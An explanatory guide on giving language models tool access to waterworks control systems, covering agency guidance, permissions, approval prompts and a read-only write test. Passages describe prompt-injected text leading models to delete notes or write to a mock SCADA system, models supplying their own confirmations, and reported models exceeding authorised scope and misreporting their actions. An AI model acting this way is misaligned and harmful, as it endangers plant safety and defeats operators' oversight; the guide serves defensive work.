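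Even 30,000 test commands would help only if they resembled real use. In continuous operation, conversations grow longer, sensors fail, several people give instructions, and the model's provider may replace the model. Errors may also cluster. A model that misreads the direction of one valve could repeat the mistake every time the valve needs adjusting.

An average also weights every error equally. In Erlangen, a wrong label in a text field and a motor that sped up instead of slowing down each counted as one failed command. Before letting a model write to real controllers, the waterworks could send its commands to a simulated PLC for a few months while operators continue to run the pumps. Engineers could then compare the model's commands with the operators' and review the most serious differences first.

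## What government guidance says about giving AI access to control systems

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint advice on using AI in industrial control for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as waterworks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the NSA, the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology (OT) is the agencies' term for programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including PLCs and SCADA.

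The advice covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents. The agencies describe any action under it as voluntary, and it does not override existing legal duties. Ignoring it does not in itself break any rule, although an auditor or insurer could still ask a waterworks why it did so.

### Where language models belong in the plant

The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a common way to divide a plant's computers into levels.

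| Level | At the waterworks | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and pump motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | PLCs | Small predictive models that detect faults |
| 2 | SCADA | Predictive models that warn operators early |
| 3 | Historian | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents that help with business processes |

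According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and doesn't forbid anything.

Tool servers make the levels harder to apply. If the model runs in a cloud service and the engineer's chat application runs on an office computer, both are at level 4 or above. But a tool server that offers `write_node` lets the model change a setpoint in a PLC at level 1. A plant that uses this scheme should therefore record both the level where the model runs and the lowest level at which a tool can change something.

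### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible but false information.

"Safety" here always means physical safety, and the agencies' examples of dangerous systems include those that deliver chemicals or treat wastewater. But the agencies don't define a safety decision. Overriding an emergency stop is clearly one, and raising pump 3 from 38 to 40 Hz in normal operation probably isn't. The chlorine dose is harder to classify, because a change from 1 to 1.1 milligrams per litre is routine but a change to 10 could harm people. The waterworks could settle this by treating a setpoint as safety-related if the PLC accepts any value that could injure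 someone.

Even without a write tool, a model can in effect make a safety decision, for example if a technician asks it whether the air in an empty tank is safe to breathe and climbs in because of the answer. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. In the tank example, the technician needs a gas detector to make that check.

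### Sending data out of the plant

The agencies prefer that a plant push data to a separate AI system, so that the AI has no persistent connection into the control network. For data sent to a business network, they recommend one-way transfers and intermediate storage that the plant audits.

When a model calls `read_node`, most of the tool servers in the earlier sections send a request into the plant, often over a session that stays open. Even a read-only tool server departs from the agencies' preference, because anyone who took it over would have a route to the OPC UA server.

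The waterworks could follow the advice and still use a tool server. A program inside the plant could copy selected values to a database on the office network every minute, and the tool server would connect only to that database. If the model called a write tool by mistake, it would change only the copy, and pump 3 would keep running at the same speed. The plant could prevent data from flowing back with a data diode, a hardware device that lets data through only one way. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from five US agencies and departments, lists data diodes among the usual means of separating control networks.

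With this arrangement, the values are up to a minute old, and the engineer can ask only about those that someone chose to export. Neither limit matters much to an engineer investigating why pump 3 stopped overnight. The tool server should still have read-only access to the database, since a falsified copy would mislead people just as a falsified historian would.

### Access rights and a separate identity

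The December advice on access rights is brief. Plants should control who can view, access or modify their OT data, and they should protect AI systems with ordinary measures such as access controls and encryption.

The agencies also recommend that the AI's identity in logs be distinct from the usual user and machine identifiers. Several arrangements in the earlier sections don't meet this recommendation. At Fermilab, pacsys writes under the physicist's own login. In the historian example, the model shares the account `pi-reports` with a laboratory script, so an investigator couldn't tell from the account name which of them had changed a value.

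A dedicated account for the tool server would solve this, but the tool server would still have to log which engineer typed the request.

The agencies mention read-only access in one example, a predictive maintenance system that can read plant data and produces recommendations. They use the example to illustrate monitoring and don't recommend read-only access for AI in general.

### When a person has to decide

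The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but they don't rule it out. If an AI only makes recommendations, they suggest putting those through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They warn that if it acts directly on equipment, a problem can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates control logic, they want a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees.

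An approval prompt that shows the old and new values could serve this purpose for a single write, but it is less suitable for a change to a PLC program. CISA's zero trust guide describes a fuller process, in which a board reviews each proposed change for its effects on engineering, safety, operations and maintenance, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after any configuration change. If a model's edit raised pump 3's speed limit from 35.0 to 350.0, an engineer on the board would have time to compare the old and new programs, and the earlier backup would preserve the correct limit. The same process would suit even a one-word change to a tool server's configuration that enables writing.

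### What happens when the AI fails

A plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails, and its emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. This takes little work with an advisory tool server, because the pumps keep running without it and the operators lose only a source of answers.

A tool server that writes needs more preparation. Suppose a model lowers pump 3 to 20 Hz for the night and is due to raise it at 6 a.m., but the internet connection fails at 5. The PLC keeps the last setpoint it received. As the town wakes up, demand rises and the water tank starts to empty, although every device in the plant is working correctly. An engineer could prevent this by programming the PLC to return to a fixed schedule if it receives nothing from the tool server for ten minutes.

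### What vendors should disclose

The agencies want plants to write AI into their contracts with vendors. A vendor should:

- give explicit details of a product's AI features and list its software components
- explain where any models run and how the vendor uses the plant's data
- report signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- let the operator control when AI features are on or off.

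A tool server could fall outside such a contract because it contains no AI. Flow Software builds one into Timebase Historian, and Siemens lists one among the new features of WinCC. The model that uses the server may come from another company and run somewhere else, so a vendor could leave the server out of a list of AI features in good faith. A buyer should ask separately which interfaces let an outside model call functions, and whether each is active after installation. The free OPC UA wrappers usually come with no contract, so someone at the plant has to review the code.

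### Gaps in the December advice and later guidance

The December document does not mention MCP, lists of permitted tools or default permissions, and it does not ask for separate accounts for reading and writing. It says that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office and business computing, so a plant can't simply turn to them for the missing details.

Later guidance fills some of the gaps. In May 2026, six agencies, including ASD's ACSC, from five of the seven countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They wrote it for general IT environments and refer readers to the December document for governing AI in OT, but many of its recommendations apply directly to tool servers.

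| Question about a tool server | December 2025 advice | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools may the model use? | Not covered | Only approved tools and versions (ASD's ACSC) |
| How much access should it have? | Control who can modify data | The minimum its task requires (ASD's ACSC) |
| Should reading and writing be separate? | Not covered | Separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator" (ASD's ACSC) |
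| Can permissions differ between values in one PLC? | Not covered | Yes, with read and write permissions for each data point (CISA) |
| When should the system check permissions? | Not covered | At every request, and not only at startup (ASD's ACSC) |
| What should happen by default in an uncertain case? | Fall back to non-AI operation if performance or safety drops too far | Stop and ask a person (ASD's ACSC) |

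The May guidance is also stricter overall. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. On a strict reading, this would rule out letting a model set the speed of a town's water pumps, however well the plant configures the model.

ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate the danger with an agent that installs software updates and can write to a company's whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. The waterworks could have the same problem if a billing clerk with no SCADA account can use the chat application. The clerk could ask the model to slow down pump 3. The write would come from the tool server's account, and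 the OPC UA server would accept it if that account had write permission.

Two other recommendations conflict with designs from earlier sections. The first is that the people who design or operate a system, not the AI, should decide when an action needs human approval. Osprey's "selective" setting leaves that decision to Claude. The second is that agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, but heilingbrunner's extension for TIA Portal keeps its write setting in a folder where a coding agent normally edits files.

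The NSA's guidance on MCP, also from May, doesn't discuss control systems. It recommends regular network scans to find unapproved tool servers. This is sensible on an office network, but CISA's zero trust guide warns that a typical active scan may knock an old device in a plant offline. A scan would also miss tool servers that open no network port, such as the OPC Foundation's `opcua-mcp` in its default mode. The waterworks could scan only the office network, check the chat applications' settings on engineers' computers, and review which clients have sessions on its OPC UA servers.

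### Would read-only mode with a write-capable account comply?

Suppose the waterworks runs mwieczorkiewicz's OPC UA wrapper with `MCP_READ_ONLY=true`, but the wrapper logs in with an operator's account that can write to pump 3's setpoint.

This arrangement would satisfy most of the December advice. While the mode is on, the model can't change the pump through the wrapper, so a person makes every control decision. If the wrapper fails, the plant keeps running. But the OPC UA server's log would show the operator's account, so the AI would have no distinct identity. The wrapper also keeps a connection into the control network, though the agencies would prefer a one-way export.

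The waterworks could fix the identity problem by creating an account called `ai-reader` and copying the operator's permissions to it. The December document would then not clearly require the waterworks to remove the account's write permission. An auditor could cite the advice to control who can modify data, but the waterworks could reply that read-only mode does that.

The arrangement would still fail the May guidance. The model only needs to read, so an account that can also write has more than the minimum access, even in read-only mode. The NSA describes a comparable problem with the MCP server for GitHub. Users gave its tools blanket permission to act for them, which could include read and write access to all their public and private projects. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private material into public projects without the user's knowledge.

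At the waterworks, the OPC UA server's administrator can fix this by removing write permission from `ai-reader`. The model can still answer the same questions, because answering them only requires reading.

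## How an advisory deployment comes to hold write access

A plant can connect a language model only to inform people and find a year later that the model can write to its equipment, though nobody decided to allow it. How easily this happens depends partly on the tool server, and the table compares the main ones from the earlier sections. With any of them, the client application may also ask a person for approval before a write.

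| Tool server | What it can change | Writes on by default? | Who can turn them on | What else could refuse a write | Limits on values | Separate accounts for reading and writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC Foundation | Values, methods, history, nodes, robots | Yes | Already on | Account, node or PLC | None described | None described |
| kukapay | Values | Yes | Already on | Account, node or PLC | None | No |
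| midhunxavier | Values, methods | Yes | Already on | Account, node or PLC | None described | No |
| mwieczorkiewicz | Values | Yes | Whoever starts the program | Read-only mode, if on; then account, node or PLC | None described | No |
| Inductive Automation's module | Whatever the plant's own scripts change | No tools at first | Engineers who write the scripts | The script, perhaps the gateway | Only those in the script | Not documented |
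| jsgorana | Tags, projects | No | Whoever edits the client's configuration | Write setting, optional tag list | None described | No |
| Nodeblue | Tags, and whatever a script can reach | No | Whoever edits the start command | Start-up option, or a script missing from the gateway | None described | No |
| WhiskeyHouse | Tags, projects, and scripts if enabled | Partly | Whoever edits its settings | Gateway permissions, or a shortened tag script | None described | No |
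| WinCC OA | Data points, and in newer versions ranges and alarms | Depends on which `TOOLS` line takes effect | Whoever edits the server's configuration | Tool list, data point range or PLC | Ranges, which another tool can change | No, one token in the sample |
| `indyiq-pi-mcp` | Nothing, according to its README | No | Its developer, through an update | PI account, or `DisableWrites` | Not applicable | One account, which the user chooses |
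| heilingbrunner | PLC code in the project | No | Whoever edits the workspace's configuration | `--allow-write`, then a dialog | None described | No |
| TiaCommander | PLC code, and programs in running PLCs | Yes | Already on | PLC password, if the plant withholds it | None described | No |
| pacsys | Device settings | No | Whoever edits the device list | Device list and limits, then ACNET | Range, step and rate, all optional | Reading needs no login, writing does |

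Where writes are off by default, anyone who can edit a settings file or a start command can usually turn them on. The administrator of the PLC, SCADA system or historian doesn't have to agree and may never find out. Most of the tool servers also use one login for both reading and writing.

### How write access arrives unnoticed

If an engineer starts the OPC Foundation's `opcua-mcp` without naming a profile, it runs with the `full` profile, which includes `Write` and `Call`. The deployment then has write access that nobody chose. A later reviewer will find no request for it and no changed setting, only a start command that doesn't name a profile.

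Start-up settings are recorded, but often in a file that several people share. With mwieczorkiewicz's OPC UA wrapper, deleting `MCP_READ_ONLY=true` gives the model the `opcua_write` tool after the next restart. If engineers keep the configuration in a shared project folder, one of them can delete the line and the others get the change with their next update. In the code editor VS Code, a user who trusts a folder also trusts the tool server configurations inside it. VS Code's advice is therefore to review those files before trusting the folder, including changes made by other people.

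Unneeded rights on an account have no effect until somebody adds a tool that can use them. In the historian example, `pi-reports` had held write access for years, since an administrator granted it with laboratory results in mind. The access began to matter when a colleague who was concerned about sensor errors added a second tool server with the same password.

A second tool server can also arrive in a plugin. According to Anthropic, Claude Code plugins can contain tool servers, which start automatically once a user enables the plugin. An engineer who wanted a plugin for writing reports might get a database tool with it. A company can prevent this with a `managed-mcp.json` file. Anthropic says Claude Code then loads only the tool servers that administrators have provided, plus any that belong to the application that started the session, and users can't add others. But the file covers only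 Claude Code, so an engineer could still connect the same tool server to another chat application.

An administrator can also grant write access by permitting a script tool such as Nodeblue's `execute_script`, even if they only wanted a report on conveyor speeds.

Updates can add tools as well. For example, OPC Foundation's *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp 2.0.0-preview.4* lists `robotics_vision_pick`, which has a robot pick up an object using a camera. A plant whose start command accepts any preview version could gain such a tool overnight.

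### When the tool list changes after approval

MCP allows a server to change its list of tools while a client application is connected. Under an earlier version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a server that supports this should send a notice when the list changes. Spring (2025), which makes a toolkit for Java programmers, promoted such changes as a feature because models "can immediately use the new capabilities". In a plant, a conversation that began with only read tools could therefore gain a write tool partway through.

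Client applications handle the notice differently. Claude Code fetches the new list automatically, according to Anthropic. The code editor Zed has also done so since a change by Sørnes and Zubiaga, *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*. In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that Cursor's command-line program ignored new tools until the session restarted. The same user had seen this problem in Claude Code, so Claude Code's behaviour seems to depend on the version. Ignoring the notice only delays the new tool, because client applications read the list again whenever they restart, as *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found. On an engineer's laptop, that may be every morning.

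The user may not learn that a tool has changed. In April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison warned that client applications did not tell users when a tool's description changed. *ETDI* (2025) added that a changed tool may trigger no new approval prompt if its name stays the same, and *MCP-38* reported in March 2026 that users still received no alert. Anthropic's description of the automatic refresh in Claude Code doesn't mention a new approval.

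A new tool on the list can still meet a prompt when the model first calls it. VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents* distinguishes between enabling a tool, which lets the model choose it, and approving a call. Whether the prompt appears then depends on what the user has approved before:

| Earlier approval | What changes on the tool server | Does the client ask again? |
|---|---|---|
| `read_tags` only | `write_tag` appears | Yes, if it normally asks |
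| Every tool on the server | `write_tag` appears | No |
| `get_pump_status` only | An engineer adds a write to its script | Probably not, because the name is the same |

A tool can also stay on the model's list after an administrator has removed it. If Claude Code can't fetch the new list, it keeps the old one. On its newer connection type, if the channel for notices has closed repeatedly, Claude Code can wait about six hours before reopening it. An administrator who hides `write_node` after an incident can't assume that it will disappear from the model's list immediately, so the tool server has to refuse the call as well.

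A plant can already save the reply to `tools/list` when it approves a tool server and have a script compare the current reply with the saved one every night. The comparison would catch a new tool or an edited description, but it would miss the write that the engineer added to `get_pump_status`, because that tool's description didn't change.

### Standing approvals

An approval prompt could stop a write from any of these routes, but many client applications don't have one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced how 41 popular open-source programs handle an ordinary MCP tool call. By default, 32 had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 toolkits for building them. Only seven, among them VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompted for approval before ordinary calls. A year earlier, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context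 Protocol* had described a prompt before each call as the normal default, so a plant should test whether its own application has one before relying on it.

Tool servers rarely ask for confirmation themselves. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in MCP's official registry have no confirmation step. Some developers leave it out because they expect the client application to ask. When the researchers paired such tools with the 25 applications, 61% of the combinations required no human approval. The share fell to 48% when they added seven commercial applications, including Claude Code.

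Several tool servers require confirmation from the model itself: jsgorana's uses `confirm=true`, and TiaCommander uses a fixed sentence. Yao and colleagues tested this method on a server that stored notes, where text the model read contained an instruction to delete a note the user had not mentioned. In the runs where that text did not mention `confirm=true`, the models attempted 169 such deletions and supplied the confirmation themselves in 127 of them. One of the five models attempted no unwanted deletions in any run, so the choice of model matters a great deal, but the confirmation added little protection.

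Even where the application requires approval for tool calls, people have good reasons to turn off the prompts. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a user wanted to skip the prompt for a tool that only keeps a log, because the prompt interrupted the work every time. That seems sensible, and an engineer whose assistant reads forty temperatures an hour would probably want the same.

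A single approval can cover more than the user intended. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, an approval that a user saves permanently normally applies to all later sessions in the same code repository. A single rule such as `mcp__plant__*` would approve every tool on a server named `plant`. Users also can't limit an approval for an MCP tool to particular arguments. If an engineer approves kukapay's `write_opcua_node` to update a display label, the approval also covers changes to the chlorine dose.

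A rule that denies a tool overrides any approval, and the model no longer receives the tool. An administrator who denies `mcp__plant__opcua_write` from the start can let engineers approve the rest of the server without much worry, as long as the write tool keeps its name.

A 2025 test in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by veganmosfet, showed that a document could lead a model to write to a mock SCADA system after the user had given standing approval.

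Asking for approval more often also means more unnecessary prompts. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every application asked about every tool that lacked a read-only or non-destructive label. The share of combinations without approval would fall from 61% to about 5%. But for harmless tools that looked risky, users would get a prompt in 83% of combinations instead of 33%, and more users would presumably look for the "always allow" button.

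### Telling the model not to write

Putting "never change a setpoint" in the model's instructions doesn't remove its ability to write, and neither does the written guidance for WinCC OA. Anthropic says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

How well models stay within their instructions also varies between versions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

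In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests raised safety concerns (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). For a plant, the two faults together are worse than either alone, because an engineer who reads only the model's summary might not learn of a write that went beyond the request.

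OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but they reflect OpenAI's standards, not the needs of a waterworks. A plant that uses a cloud service may receive a new version without choosing it, and an instruction that worked with the old version may work less well with the new one. A read-only account on the OPC UA server gives the same protection with either version.

### One deployment from January to July

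This example is invented, but its settings work as their developers describe. A waterworks has a change control board that reviews changes to PLC programs, accounts and connections to the control network, but not changes to settings on engineers' own computers.

| Month | What changed | Who decided | Would change control notice? | Can the model change pump 3's speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Historian assistant with its own read-only account | Maintenance manager | Yes, and it approves | No |
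| March | OPC UA wrapper in read-only mode, with an operator's account | Engineer on call | Yes, but it looks only at the program | No, the wrapper refuses |
| April | Standing approval for every tool on the wrapper | The same engineer | No | No, the wrapper refuses |
| June | Read-only mode switched off | A colleague | No | Yes, without a prompt |

In January, the maintenance manager installs `indyiq-pi-mcp` in Claude Code so that engineers can ask about past faults. The PI administrator creates a new read-only account for it. The board approves the installation, and so far the waterworks has done everything right.

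By March, the engineer on call wants live readings because the historian's data arrives a few minutes late. The engineer adds mwieczorkiewicz's wrapper with `MCP_READ_ONLY=true`. A new OPC UA account would take two weeks, so the engineer uses the existing login of an operator's display. The board sees "read-only mode" on the form and approves the connection. Nobody checks the account's permissions because the account isn't new.

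Claude Code now prompts for approval before every reading. In April, the engineer adds the rule `mcp__plant__*`. This is reasonable at the time because every tool the wrapper offers in this mode is classed as read-only.

In June, a colleague wants the assistant to follow the tank level continuously, which requires `opcua_subscribe`, a tool hidden in read-only mode. The colleague could add it to `MCP_ALLOWED_TOOLS` but doesn't know about that setting and deletes `MCP_READ_ONLY=true` instead. After the restart, the subscription works. The model now also has `opcua_write`, which the rule from April covers.

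An operator types, "Tank 2 is getting low, can you deal with it?" The model finds pump 3's setpoint and raises it from 30 to 34 Hz without a confirmation prompt appearing. The OPC UA server accepts the write because the session has an operator's rights, and the PLC accepts it because 34 Hz is below its limit. The tank refills and the operator may well be pleased, so people are less likely to ask how an advisory assistant was able to change the pump's speed.

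The colleague gave the model write access in June, but March was the easiest time to prevent it. If the wrapper had logged in with a read-only account, the colleague would still have got the subscription, and the OPC UA server would have refused the write in July. The board was reviewing the connection then, in March, and its form would have needed one more question, about what the account could do in any other program.

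### Could any OPC UA client do the same?

An engineer at the waterworks could reasonably object that the language model isn't the problem, because anyone with the operator's login could have changed pump 3's speed with an ordinary OPC UA client. MathWorks' *Write Values to Node Using OPC UA Explorer* describes one that has been able to write since R2026a. The user connects to the server, selects a node with write access and writes a value. On this view, the permissions fault existed before the assistant did and would remain if the assistant were removed.

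The objection is largely right. The remedy is the same with or without a model, and it also protects the plant from a careless script or a stolen password. It would make little sense to spend months on approval prompts while leaving an account with too many rights on the same network.

But the same write access is more likely to cause an unwanted write when a model has it. With OPC UA Explorer, a person has to pick the node and enter the value. In July, the operator mentioned only a tank, and the model chose the pump, the setpoint and the value. Within seconds, a model can also search the server for other nodes or try again after an error.

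The request may not come from a person at the plant. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, four of the five models carried out a deletion requested in text they had read, in 479 of 960 runs. An ordinary OPC UA client doesn't follow instructions in the text it displays. If operators have used an account for ten years without an accident, that record is good evidence about the operators but weak evidence of what will happen when a model uses the account and reads their e-mail.

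Permissions also aren't enough in every case. If the waterworks later wants the model to set pump 3 between 20 and 45 Hz, the account needs write access, and the tool server or the PLC has to enforce the limits. An advisory assistant is easier to restrict because it doesn't need write access.

### Trying a write that should fail

A plant can check an advisory deployment by attempting a write that the plant system ought to refuse. Asking the model to make the attempt would prove little. It might decline, or have no write tool that day, and the account could still have the right. The test should use the deployed account in a different program:

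1. The PLC programmer creates a test variable that no part of the control program reads, and gives it the same permissions as pump 3's setpoint.
2. An engineer writes 1 to it with an account that is supposed to have write access, and reads it back. This shows that the variable is writable at all.
3. On the computer where the tool server runs, the engineer starts an ordinary OPC UA client with the tool server's account and certificate. The OPC UA server may assign rights by network address or certificate, so a test from another computer could give a different answer.
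4. The engineer tries to write 2.
5. The engineer reads the variable again with the account from step 2. It should still be 1.

The client has to send the write request to the server. Some programs may block the request themselves when a node appears to be read-only, in which case the engineer has tested only the program. OPC UA Explorer shows the user's access level for each node, which is useful for a first look, but the engineer still needs to attempt the write because a server can report access levels that differ from those it enforces.

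| Result of step 4 | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `Bad_UserAccessDenied` | The account has no right to write here | Nothing, the test has passed |
| `Bad_NotWritable` | The variable is closed to everyone | Correct the test variable and repeat |
| An error about the value's type or range | The server rejected the number and perhaps not the account | Repeat with a valid number |
| Success | The account can write | Remove the right, then repeat |
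| Success, but unverified | The server passed the value on | Treat it as a success |
| No connection | The test never reached the permissions | Fix the connection and repeat |

If the server returns the unverified success that the OPC Foundation defines, the variable may still be 1 in step 5. The account had the right to write, even if this value was lost on the way.

A refused write tests only one service and one set of permissions. The engineer should also try calling a harmless method, because an account that can't write values may still be able to call methods. If the server keeps a history, the engineer should try writing a value there too. For the historian assistant, the equivalent test is to write a new value to a test tag that no output point uses, once through PI Web API and once through AVEVA's software library. If the computer also has TIA Portal, someone should check whether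 the assistant's Windows account belongs to the Openness group.

A passed test can also go out of date when an administrator adds a role to the account or replaces the OPC UA server. A short script could attempt the write every night and raise an alarm if it succeeds. In the example, the first run would have raised the alarm in March, three months before the colleague deleted the read-only setting.
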